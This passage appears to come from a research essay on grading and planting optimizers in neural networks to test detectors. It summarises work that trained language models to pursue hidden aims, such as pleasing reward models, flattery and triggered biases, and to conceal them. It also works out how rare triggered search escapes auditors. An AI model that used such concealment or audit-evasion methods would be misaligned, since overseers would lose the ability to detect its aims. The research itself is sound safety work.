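Psychologists have a form of the redirection test that doesn't require looking inside the subject. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) explains this test, called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of food pellet. Experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, and later offer both levers without delivering any food. An animal that chooses by expected outcome avoids the lever for the flavour paired with illness, while an animal acting from habit does not distinguish between the levers. After long training under suitable conditions, animals can change from choosing by outcome to acting from habit.

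The robot with only habits would fail any test of this kind. Nothing in it represents the charger, so an experimenter who wants it to go elsewhere has to rewrite its instructions one by one. It is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it neither compares alternatives nor represents an objective. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay on how search might look in real networks, draws a similar conclusion about a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who hardly calculates and relies instead on instincts developed through years of calculation.

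A habits-only network belongs at zero on the scale. It is also a good matched control, because it can make the same moves as a planted network and even have the same training history. A network that scores zero can still be unsafe. If a monitor has learned the habit of approving a certain kind of attack, it will approve the attack without any search, and people will need another method to detect the habit.

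### Search share and the three kinds of switch

The simplest way to grade search share is a mixed policy, which follows the search with probability λ and habit otherwise. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, then

π(*a* | *s*) = λ π<sub>search</sub>(*a* | *s*) + (1 − λ) π<sub>habit</sub>(*a* | *s*).

This formula describes a network that switches at random, with the same odds at each decision. A network could also switch by situation, for example by searching only when it handles requests about money, or it could search only after a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase. All three kinds of switching can have the same λ averaged over the network's whole period of use, but a detector's chance of finding the search differs greatly between them.

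Suppose that a network makes a million decisions, that λ is 1 percent, and that a detector can recognise the search only while it is running. An auditor examines 300 decisions in a row. If the network switches to search at random, the chance that at least one of them involves search is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent. If the network uses search only on one type of request, the auditor is certain to examine a searched decision if any of the 300 requests are of that type, and otherwise has no chance of doing so. If a phrase sets off a single run of 10,000 searched decisions, a randomly chosen stretch of 300 overlaps with that run about 1 percent of the time, and an auditor who finishes before anyone uses the phrase will miss the run entirely.

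A detection threshold stated as a value of λ therefore means little unless experimenters also report the kind of switch, the inputs they used, and whether the search keeps running when habit makes the decision. A plant that searches every time and discards 99 percent of the results has the same λ as one that searches 1 percent of the time and uses every result, but it gives a detector of internal activity a hundred times as many chances to find the search.

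### Effective share

Search often chooses the action that habit would have chosen anyway. Effective share leaves those decisions out and counts only the ones that would have been different without the search:

effective share = λ × (fraction of searched decisions in which search and habit disagree).

If search handles 20 percent of decisions and selects a different action from habit in 10 percent of those, its effective share, the fraction of all decisions it changes, is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. In 1,000 decisions, search handles 200 and changes 20. If the system switches between search and habit at random, an auditor needs 14 decisions for a 95 percent chance of including one that search handled, but 149 for the same chance of including one that search changed.

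The disagreement rate must be measured on the decisions that the search handles. A network that searches in 2 percent of cases, all of them cases where habit would produce a different choice, also has an effective share of 2 percent.

Experimenters need to compare search and habit in the same state, one decision at a time, or later consequences will distort the count of decisions that search drives. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested the idea that a goal-directed process can select a whole sequence of habitual actions. If search picks one of two ten-step routines and habit carries it out, search makes only one decision in ten, but choosing the other routine could change all ten actions. For planted optimizers of this kind, experimenters should report both the share of decisions that search makes and the share of actions that follow from those decisions.

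Performance is a poor measure of effective share. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to separate planning from habit and found that people's choices reflected both. In the usual version, people first choose between A and B. Each usually leads to a different state, but in 30 percent of trials the destinations swap. A second choice may then earn a reward. If A leads to B's usual state and a reward follows, a planner becomes more inclined to choose B next time, while someone acting on simple habit becomes more inclined to repeat A.

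The two strategies therefore make visibly different choices, but in Akam and colleagues' simulations the planner won a reward in 55.7 percent of trials and the habitual strategy in 55.8 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning brought no gain in this task. Search could therefore change many decisions in the task without visibly affecting the score.

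Choices can also be misleading. Akam and colleagues built a habit that used the location of the last reward as a cue, with rules such as "after a reward in A's usual state, choose A". On a simplified version of the task, standard analyses would classify it as a planner. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version meant to block such rules, in which the likely and unlikely destinations of the first choice occasionally swap. Experimenters who estimate search share from behaviour need similar changes in their environments, or they may count such habits as search.

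### Share in networks without a switch

Many trained networks probably have no point at which search takes over from heuristics. Like *Searching for Searching for Search*, the essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects networks to use heuristics in place of a clean, repeated search step, and it expects no threshold at which optimization begins. The essay says that its argument would need rethinking for recurrent networks. The Sokoban network is recurrent, running the same layers several times before each move, so it is not a clear counterexample, even though it repeatedly applies the same operations to extend its paths.

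Search and habit can also combine at the level of values. A formula that psychologists use, given in *Reliance on model-based and model-free control in obesity*, adds the two estimates of an action's value with a weight ω:

*Q*<sub>net</sub> = ω *Q*<sub>search</sub> + (1 − ω) *Q*<sub>habit</sub>

The weight ω sets how much search counts within each decision, whereas λ is the share of decisions made by search. Suppose search rates "right" 4 points above "left", and habit rates "left" 1 point above "right". The combined advantage of "right" is 4ω − (1 − ω), or 5ω − 1, which is positive only when ω exceeds 0.2. A network that always takes the action with the higher combined value therefore never goes right at ω = 0.15 and always does at ω = 0.25. A mixed policy with λ at 0.2 would go right in a fifth of such cases.

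In a blended network, the nearest equivalent to effective share is how much behaviour changes when experimenters disable the parts that carry out the search. Taufeeque and colleagues did this by erasing what certain channels remembered from the previous step while letting them respond to the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold planned paths reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the memory of 37 of these channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3 percent, while doing the same to 37 channels outside this group reduced it by 10.5 percent. The comparison between the two sets of 37 is the most informative, because disabling any part of a network may cause some general damage.

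These figures don't measure the share of decisions that search drives, because one wrong push can make a Sokoban puzzle impossible and a small change in behaviour can therefore cause many failures. Suppose each puzzle takes 50 moves, disabling the search changes 2 percent of moves at random, and every changed move makes the puzzle impossible. The network would then solve only 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36 percent, of the puzzles it used to solve. To measure the effective share, experimenters should compare the intact and disabled networks move by move on the same boards.

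Even that comparison can overestimate the share if disabling components causes general damage, or underestimate it if backup components take over, as with the 122 goal heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues could blind with little effect. Disabling larger and larger groups, alongside random groups of the same size, would show how much the estimate depends on the number of components disabled.

### Which combinations are possible

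Experimenters can vary search depth, the explicitness of the objective and the share of behaviour that search drives separately over part of their range. For example, the Sokoban network learned on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of the connections that extend its paths by 1.4. This lengthened its plans without giving it a new goal. At a depth of zero, however, the search share must also be zero, because the search compares nothing and the network has only habits.

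Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe a planner that looks *k* steps ahead, like the planner defined earlier, and uses habitual values to evaluate the states where it stops. It relies only on habit when *k* is zero and only on planning when *k* is large. In their experiment, people with 0.7 seconds for each choice planned less deeply than people with 2 seconds. When only one step remained, a planner could look either one step ahead or not at all, so a limit on depth was indistinguishable from a mixture of search and habit.

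Breaking the results down by delay can distinguish a shallow search that makes every decision from a deeper one that makes only some of them. In the earlier choice between a small immediate reward on the left and a larger delayed one on the right, the delay is equally likely to be any number of steps from 1 to 8, and habit always goes left. An agent whose every decision is made by a search of depth 4 goes right half the time. So does an agent that uses a search of depth 8 for a random half of its decisions and habit for the rest, so both have an effective share of 50 percent. But the first agent always goes right for delays of 1 to 4 and never for longer ones, whereas the second goes right half the time at every delay.

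An explicit goal also limits how shallow the search can be. If the goal is a stored pair of coordinates and the search scores only arrival at the charger, a shallow search scores every move the same until the charger is within the search depth. An experimenter can fix this by adding an evaluation of distant squares, but if the network learns that evaluation, part of the goal moves into a value function and becomes less explicit.

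| Combination | What happens |
|---|---|
| Depth of zero, share above zero | Impossible, because there is no search to hand decisions to |
| Habits only, depth above zero | Impossible for the same reason |
| Deep search, exact value function | Possible, but steps after the first change nothing |
| Shallow search, distant goal, no evaluation | Possible, but the search has no basis for choosing |
| Large search share, no disagreement with habit | Possible, but the effective share is zero and further training may remove the search |

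The last combination may be unstable because training rewards a network for its outputs, so a search that never changes them earns no reward. The animals that became habitual after long training suggest a similar drift, although a planted network may not behave like an animal. Depth and share may also vary from one decision to the next. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, treat the point at which planning gives way to habit as something to optimize. If a planted network worked this way, changing the test problems could alter both depth and share.

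### Why a single score would mislead

Converting each scale to a number between 0 and 1 and averaging them can give different optimizers the same score. Suppose the greatest depth in a trial is 8, and the experimenter gives a stored goal 1 point and a spread-out goal half a point. An optimizer that searches to depth 8 with a stored goal, but in only 1 percent of decisions, scores (1 + 1 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.67. One that searches to depth 4 with a spread-out goal in every decision scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A probe for stored goals might find the first and miss the second, while a short behavioural test might do the opposite, so a detection threshold of 0.67 would not describe either detector.

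The half point is also arbitrary. The forms of explicitness have an order, but nothing establishes that a spread-out goal lies halfway between a stored one and none. Averaging also gives credit for a stored goal and a deep search even when the share is zero, meaning that search drives none of the behaviour. Multiplying the numbers would fix that, but it would still treat doubling the depth as equal to doubling the share, and a detector might respond to only one of them.

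Experimenters can instead choose a reference plant and change one scale at a time. With four depths, three forms of goal and four shares, this takes 9 kinds of plant, compared with 48 for every combination. The shorter design could miss, for example, that a detector finds spread-out goals only when the search runs often, so a few plants that are weak on two scales at once are worth adding.

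## Planting an optimizer of known strength in a network

Experimenters can plant a search of a stated strength in four main ways, which differ most in how reliable the stated strength is.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Knowledge of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | A program that performs the search | Weights that run the program | Exact, because the experimenter wrote the program |
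| Imitation | A planner's choices on many problems | A network that makes similar choices | The planner's depth is certain, but the network's is not |
| Interchange intervention training | A causal model of the search, with a part of the network assigned to each variable | A trained network whose parts play those roles | Good for the variables in the model, on the kinds of input tested |
| Fine-tuning a language model | Documents or conversations that convey an aim | A language model that acts on the aim | Only a rate of behaviour |

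### Compiling a planner into weights

*Tracr* compiles a program into a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations transform each item in a sequence separately, while others select certain items and average their contents. The compiler works out which values each operation can produce, turns each operation into a block of weights, and arranges the blocks in layers. The network's algorithm is the one in the program because the network isn't trained.

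The programs that come with the compiler do tasks such as counting, sorting and checking parentheses. A compiled planner could make the earlier choice between "left" and "right". Suppose the network receives the rewards on each side for the next eight steps. A program could average the first *d* rewards on each side and choose the side with the higher average. To reduce the depth *d* from 4 to 3, the experimenter would change one constant and compile again. Both networks would have the same number of layers.

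That program is simple because neither side offers any further choices. On the robot's grid, the value of a square at depth *d* depends on the best value among its neighbours at depth *d* − 1, so the values have to be calculated in order of depth. The compiler puts dependent operations in successive layers, so a ten-step planner would need many more layers than a two-step planner, and a detector could tell the two apart by counting layers. Adding blank layers to the shallower network would equalise the count, but they are easy to recognise.

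Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights. They also give each variable its own dimensions in the network's working memory, so a researcher can read the variables directly from the activations. The compiler's developers tried to make the networks more realistic by squeezing this memory into fewer dimensions. One network, which calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", performed just as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the program's, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The network had apparently begun to store each item's destination as a single number, whereas the program gives every possible destination its own dimension.

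A similar change to a planted optimizer could make its objective less explicit without affecting its behaviour. Experimenters therefore need to measure the dose after they finish modifying the network.

### Imitating a planner of fixed depth

To plant an optimizer by imitation, experimenters run a planner of depth *d* on many problems, record its choices and train a network to predict them. This works with any type of network and produces ordinary weights. However, training compares only the network's choices with the planner's, so it rewards any method that reproduces them, including methods that involve no search.

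In the left-or-right problem, a planner of depth 4 goes right whenever the delay is 4 steps or fewer. A network given the delay can copy this behavior perfectly with the rule "go right if the delay is at most 4", without comparing any rewards. The two would behave differently only if the experimenter changed the rewards. If going left gave 4 points and going right still gave 3, the planner would always go left, while the network would continue to follow its rule.

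Varying the rewards during training makes such rules harder to find, but it helps less when the network imitates a shallow planner. Suppose each step on each side is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. A planner of depth 1 responds to only two rewards, which have 4<sup>2</sup> = 16 combinations, and a network could memorise the right choice for each. There are 256 combinations at depth 2, 65,536 at depth 4, and more than four billion at depth 8. Training therefore favours learning the calculation more strongly as the planner's depth increases.

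Imitation is therefore least reliable for weak plants, which matter most for finding a detection threshold. If a supposed two-step searcher uses habits instead of search, a detector that finds no optimizer is correct, but the experimenter will record a miss. The threshold will then look higher than it is.

Deep planners have a different problem, which is that training may not discover the calculation at all, as happened with the six-step puzzles in *The Depth Ceiling*. An experimenter would notice a total failure, but would find it harder to notice a network that gets most choices right by combining a shallow search with habits.

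### Matching internal parts to a causal model

Interchange intervention training also sets targets for what happens inside the network. The experimenter writes a causal model, which lists the variables in a computation and how each depends on the others. The experimenter then assigns each variable to a part of the network, such as an attention head or a layer. For the left-or-right planner, the variables could be the total reward on the left within *d* steps, the total on the right, and the choice.

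Training uses activation patching, the method researchers used to study look-ahead in Leela. The training program runs the network on two inputs, a source and a base, and copies the activity of one assigned part from the source run into the base run. It makes the same swap in the causal model, then adjusts the network's weights to bring the network's output closer to the causal model's.

Suppose the base has totals of 2 on the left and 3 on the right, and the source has totals of 0 and 1. The planner goes right in both cases. If we replace the base's right-hand total with the source's, the causal model compares 2 with 1 and goes left. There is no reason to expect the same from a network that has only memorised a choice for each input. To pass many such swaps, a network needs one part that carries the right-hand total and another that compares it with the left-hand total.

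*InterpBench* points out that this method swaps activity only in parts of the network that have an assigned variable, so training does not penalize other parts for affecting the output. It found that networks trained this way did have parts outside the intended circuit that affected their output. A planted network might therefore contain both the intended search and a heuristic that influences some of its decisions.

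Its solution, strict interchange intervention training, uses three losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce:

1. **Interchange loss.** The program swaps the activity of an assigned part and compares the network's output with the causal model's output after the same swap.
2. **Strictness loss.** The program swaps the activity of an unassigned part and compares the output with the correct answer for the base, which this swap should not change.
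3. **Behaviour loss.** The network processes the base without any swap, and the program compares its output with the correct answer.

The original version adjusts the weights after calculating each loss. A later version adds the three together and adjusts the weights once, which makes training more stable:

*L* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>interchange</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>strictness</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*L*<sub>behaviour</sub>

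The weights *w* set the importance of each loss. The later version also swaps a random half of the unassigned parts at once, because swapping them one at a time lets the others learn to act as backups. Sen Sharma and colleagues found similar redundancy in the heads that carry a coding model's next task.

### What *InterpBench* built

*InterpBench* used the strict method to train 86 transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the causal model was a program compiled with *Tracr*. The other has a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers described in the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 uses that circuit to complete "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The trained networks have up to four attention heads in each layer, so some heads have no assigned role.

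The 16 main models had to score 100 percent on two measures, using inputs kept out of training. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in assigned parts after which the network gives the same output as the causal model. The second, the strict measure, is the share of swaps in unassigned parts that leave the output unchanged. The 69 models added later score between about 99.6 and 100 percent on both.

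How well a circuit is known still depends on how researchers intervene on the network. When they swapped activity between inputs, no unassigned part in the 16 main models changed the output more than 9 percent of the time, and most never changed it. When they set parts to zero instead, half of the unassigned parts in one model changed the output at least 75 percent of the time. *InterpBench* acknowledges that its circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but notes that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable. If a detector works by zeroing parts, experimenters should also use zeroing to verify the planted optimizers.

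*InterpBench* checked how realistic the weights were by comparing their distribution on one task with that of an ordinary trained network. On a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, the strict network scored 0.16 and the compiled network 6.87. However, the strict networks have unusually small gradients, which indicate how much a slight change inside a network affects its output. *InterpBench* suggests this may be why some circuit-finding methods that rely on gradients performed poorly. A detector that relies on gradients might miss a planted optimizer for the same reason, however strong the search was.

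Other researchers have since adopted the method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a network that its creators trained in this way for 70 hours on a single high-end processor. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests whether language models can work out what each component of a circuit does. It builds on *InterpBench* with 84 circuits and labels the roles of 163 of their components. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods for recovering circuits on ten *InterpBench* tasks, whose circuits have 72 to 587 connections.

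The strict method doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same procedure to 30 further programs and kept only the 8 networks that passed its check. Without such a check, experimenters could be testing their detectors largely on networks where the planting had failed.

### Whether any of these circuits search

*InterpBench*'s circuits implement simple programs. The 16 main ones perform tasks such as removing repeated words, spotting spam keywords and checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. None of them compares possible actions by their consequences. The circuits added later mostly do arithmetic or rearrange lists.

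By default, *Tracr* compiles operations that transform one item at a time into lookup tables. These include a few of the later tasks that sound like search, such as replacing a number with the next prime or reducing it until it is a multiple of 3. The compiled network would find the next prime by looking it up, as Ben looks up his next tic-tac-toe move on a card.

The strict method also doesn't control how an assigned part computes its output. If an experimenter assigned a whole planner to one layer, that layer could pass every swap test by looking up answers in a table, and the method would be no better than imitation. To plant a four-step search, the experimenter needs a causal model with separate variables for the value of each option after one, two, three and four steps. Swaps can then show whether the network calculates and uses each of these values.

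### Fine-tuning a language model to pursue a hidden aim

Nobody knows how to compile a full language model, so experimenters who want a realistic plant usually fine-tune an existing one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted the aim of pleasing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and not to reveal its aim.

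The other five biases were a check on whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits. The model exploited them more and more often as training went on, which a model with only those habits would have had no reason to do. The trained model also exploited new biases that it had just read about in a news article. Like the animals that avoid a lever once its food has made them ill, it adapted to new information about outcomes, which a fixed habit could not do.

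This is good evidence of a general aim but does not show how strong a search the model runs, if it runs one. Marks and colleagues define an objective by consistent behaviour across many settings and do not require the model to represent it internally. The model could follow a rule such as "do whatever reward models are said to like" without comparing alternatives. The rate at which it exploits the five untrained biases could serve as a dose of generalisation, but not of search depth.

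*AuditBench*, the collection of models built by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers a wider range of behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and attempts to make users emotionally attached. Some of these behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but behaves normally with everyone else.

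Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in four versions. They trained two versions on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two on 40,000 documents that described it. They also trained every version not to admit to the behaviour, using a milder form of this training on one version in each pair and a stronger form on the other.

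Across all the tools tested, the automated investigator identified the behaviour in an average of 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2 percent of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent in the first group, but lowered it by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points among models with the stronger concealment training.

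Some of the gap between the easiest and hardest models could come from the strength of the behaviour rather than the planting method. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did, but the four versions could still differ in strength. The investigator also had instructions to find a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would report one in a normal model. Most of the behaviours, such as flattery, also don't require any search.

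### Verifying the dose after planting

Experimenters can first compare the network's choices with those of a reference planner on problems where planning one step more or less changes the choice. In the left-or-right problem, a planted four-step planner should go right at a delay of 4 and left at a delay of 5. It should also match the reference planner when the rewards change. If it doesn't, the network may have learned a rule about delays instead of planning.

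Researchers can then repeat the swap tests on inputs outside the network's training data. In a four-step plant, changing the internal value for the fourth step should change the network's choice exactly when it changes the planner's. Confidence in the result depends on the number of swaps. If a network made errors in 1 percent of swaps, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent, so 300 perfect results support an error rate below 1 percent but not a rate of zero.

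They can check the effective share by disabling the search and counting the choices that change.

Experimenters should not verify a planted optimizer with the same method the detector uses. Suppose 100 networks all contain a working search, but a probe can read the search's values in only 70 of them. If experimenters discard the other 30 as failed plants and then test a detector based on the same probe, its measured hit rate will be 100 percent instead of 70.

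Even perfect results on swap tests do not prove that a network implements the proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that a network can match an algorithm in such tests without truly implementing it, and cite work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms. Experimenters can reduce this risk by writing out the most plausible alternative, such as a table of habits, and including swaps for which it and the proposed algorithm predict different choices.

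### Building matched controls

Sun and Toneva offer a useful model for building matched controls, although they were not studying optimizers. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They compiled each program and used *InterpBench*'s technique to produce 100 varied networks from it. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate.

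Sun and Toneva then measured how hard it was to tell the groups of networks apart by their internal activity, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The average was 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. Different algorithms can therefore produce clearly different internal activity even when networks do the same task about equally well.

For a planted-optimizer test, experimenters could write one program that searches four steps ahead and a control program that stores the same choices as habits. They could compile both into networks of the same size and give both the same strict training. Both need this training because it leaves marks of its own, such as small gradients. If only the planted networks had these marks, a detector could separate them from the controls without responding to search.

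Language models need equally careful controls. A good control for the model that tries to please reward models would learn the same 47 behaviours, with the same amount of training, but from documents that never link them to reward models. It should then have the habits without the general aim. For *AuditBench*, experimenters could replace the documents about hidden behaviours with an equal number about an ordinary model. They would also need to give the control the concealment training, because a detector might otherwise respond to the effects of that training.

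### Separating search from competence

Deeper planners usually make better choices, and they often need larger networks or longer training. A detector could respond to any of these differences and still produce a convincing response curve. In the left-or-right problem, accuracy rises with every step of depth up to 8, so a detector that measured only success would appear to become more sensitive as the search deepened.

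Controls can reveal this if each one copies the choices of a planner at a particular depth. The table compares two invented detectors that flag the same share of planted networks.

| Depth of planner | Planted networks flagged by both | Matched controls flagged by detector A | Matched controls flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 24% | 5% | 23% |
| 4 | 52% | 5% | 50% |
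| 8 | 96% | 5% | 95% |

Detector A distinguishes planted networks from equally competent controls, while detector B mostly responds to good choices. An experimenter who used only controls that copy the one-step planner would see false alarm rates of 5 percent for A and 9 percent for B, and might think the detectors almost equally good.

Experimenters can also choose an environment where a deeper search does worse. Suppose going left earns 1 point immediately, while going right earns 3 points on the second step but loses 5 on the sixth. A planner of depth 1 goes left and earns 1 point. A planner of depth 4 goes right, because its search reaches the 3-point gain but not the later loss, and it ends up with −2. If a detector still flags the depth-4 planner more often, good performance cannot be the reason.

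Network size and training time need separate checks. The strict method can put shallow and deep planners into networks of the same size, which removes the differences in layers that compiling creates. Training time is harder to equalise if the aim strengthens during training, as it did in Marks and colleagues' model. Later versions of that model have both a stronger aim and more training, so each version needs a control trained for the same length of time.

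*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows how to separate such differences. It compares language models designed to have interpretable internal units with an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. The release includes 35 models of varying width and sparsity, with copies saved after every 10 percent of training, so others can study the effects of size and training time separately. None of the models contains a planted search, but researchers could build a graded series of optimizers on the same plan.

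Experimenters can keep size, weights and training fixed by using a recurrent network. Garriga-Alonso described Sokoban networks that solve more levels if they can run for several extra steps before their first move. If the extra time deepens the search, experimenters could test a detector on the same network with different amounts of thinking time. Competence would still rise with thinking time, so they would still need to control for it. The approach would not work for a detector that uses only the weights, since these stay the same however long the network runs.

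## What each kind of detector responds to

Two detectors can miss the same planted optimizer for different reasons. A detector that gives the network extra computing time works only if the search still has something to compute, while one that reads future moves from the network's activations works only if the search leaves a readable trace in them. Weakening the optimizer on one scale may therefore cause the first detector to fail long before the second.

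Most proposed detectors belong to one of four families. Behavioural tests change the conditions and record what the network chooses. Probes test whether future actions can be predicted from the network's activations. Causal interventions edit a decoded plan and check whether behaviour changes to match. Trained classifiers learn to separate more goal-directed models from less goal-directed ones. Nobody has published the full graded test, so the claims below about the dose at which each detector fails are predictions.

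### A learned planner as a test case

The Sokoban network is the best system for comparing detectors, because researchers have applied the first three families to it. It has about 1.3 million parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes and four targets. It gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. Before each move it runs three layers three times, and it carries its memory over to the next move. Nobody built a planning procedure into it.

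The network's true strength as an optimizer is unknown, so a detector's success on it is only one positive result at an unmeasured strength.

### Extra thinking time

The simplest behavioural test shows the network the starting position several times before its first move counts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, and that the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) give the same figure for showing the position ten times. Levels with longer solutions benefited more. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The added time seems to prevent greedy moves that make the rest of the level impossible.

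The network also sometimes takes extra time before acting. It has no move for standing still, so it walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score. The 2024 study counted 13,702 of these cycles on one set of levels. The median cycle begins at step 4, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues.

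Several results suggest that this pacing gives the network more time to compute. The researchers used a probe to decode the network's plan and scored it against the network's later moves with F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed and invented moves. Plans scored 51 percent at the start of a cycle and 68 percent at comparable moments outside cycles. They then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 points otherwise. When the researchers forced the network to take six thinking steps first, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. They also retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving, and standing still replaced many of its cycles.

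Pacing complicates the test, because a network that already paced for as long as it needed would gain nothing from extra thinking steps. The benefit of these steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, but on medium-difficulty levels it slowly declined after 200 million. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had become better at judging when to think. A smaller gain is therefore only weak evidence that the network searches less well.

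The gain from extra computing steps should increase with search depth, but only in networks that can use those steps to search deeper. The first planted optimizers the test misses should be shallow searches that finish within the network's normal number of steps. It should also miss a compiled planner that always stops at a depth of four, however long the planner runs. The test could also raise false alarms, because a network that relies on habits could improve with extra steps if information needs several of them to spread across the board. It therefore needs matched controls as much as any probe does.

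### A moved goal

The other common behavioural test is to move the goal and check whether the network's choices change accordingly. Arghal and colleagues, whose probes for goal squares appeared earlier, also ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model each grid as text, with one token per square, and had it reason in writing before choosing each step. They generated ten grids for each combination of five grid sizes and six wall densities, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

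The model's share of optimal moves fell as grids grew larger and walls denser. A tester who used that share to score goal-directedness would rate the same model lower on harder grids, although its goal had not changed. Arghal and colleagues therefore compared each grid with equally difficult versions, made by reflecting, rotating or transposing it, or by swapping the start and the goal. They found no significant difference on any measure, as expected of a model that follows the goal and has no preferred direction.

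Objects that look like goals are harder to interpret. In one version of the task, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still collected the now useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In a version with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. A tester could take this for a second goal, but it could equally be a habit of approaching keys, which usually matter in puzzles.

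A robot can follow a moved goal without searching. On the robot's open grid, the rule "if the charger is further right, go right" leads to the charger wherever the experimenter puts it. Walls that force the robot to move away from the charger first would defeat the rule. The test can also miss a robot that does search. If that robot stores the charger's coordinates in its weights, it would keep heading for the old corner, just as a robot with only habits would. If both robots receive the walls as input, blocking the usual path would tell them apart, because only the one that searches would go round.

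Where the goal is supplied, a moved-goal test should follow search share more closely than effective share. In the earlier system, search handles 20 percent of decisions and disagrees with habit in a tenth of those, so it changes 2 percent of all decisions. If the tester moves the goal to a place where search and habit always disagree, search changes 20 percent of all decisions. The test should fail first when the search share is low or the search is too shallow to detect that the goal has moved.

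### Future moves in the activations

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square of the Sokoban board. The probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plan without training a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one activation for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 and found 20 that represent the movement of boxes, 10 that represent the movement of the player and 29 that combine several directions. A strong activation in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box right from that square when a box reaches it. Some channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict moves from 10 to 50 steps ahead. Having both kinds lets the network store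 two different pushes that it will make from the same square at different times. The researchers trained four more networks independently, and these developed similar channels.

These channels encode more than the visible contents of the board. When the researchers estimated each channel's activity from those contents alone, the correlation with its real activity was below 0.2. When they also used the network's future moves, the correlation averaged 0.66 for the channels that represent boxes.

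A probe may predict an action 50 steps ahead even if the network does not search 50 steps ahead. If a robot follows one fixed instruction for each square, its current position determines its whole route. A probe that reads only that position could learn to predict the robot's fifth move from now, even though the network has computed only the next one. A matched control with the same routes would reveal this, as would changing the instructions on a few distant squares while leaving the probe unchanged.

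Probes should respond more strongly to deeper searches, because a deeper search computes more about later actions. They should fail first on searches of one or two steps, which leave little to read beyond the next move. They should be much less sensitive to effective share, because a search that runs at every decision produces a plan to decode even if habit overrules it nearly every time. Something similar happened in the chess puzzles where Leela found the winning move and then played another. The experimenter would have to train the probe on what the search recommends, because a probe trained to predict what the network *does* would learn to read the habit.

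### Editing the plan

Editing a decoded plan works like the redirection test, except that it changes the plan instead of the goal. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* combined probes with interventions for chess in 2024, but over only a few moves. The Sokoban work extended the approach to long plans and ordinary levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four main probes. They measured how well each one predicted, then edited the network's activations until the probe's output changed and checked whether the network's behavior changed to match. "Best case" counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives works.

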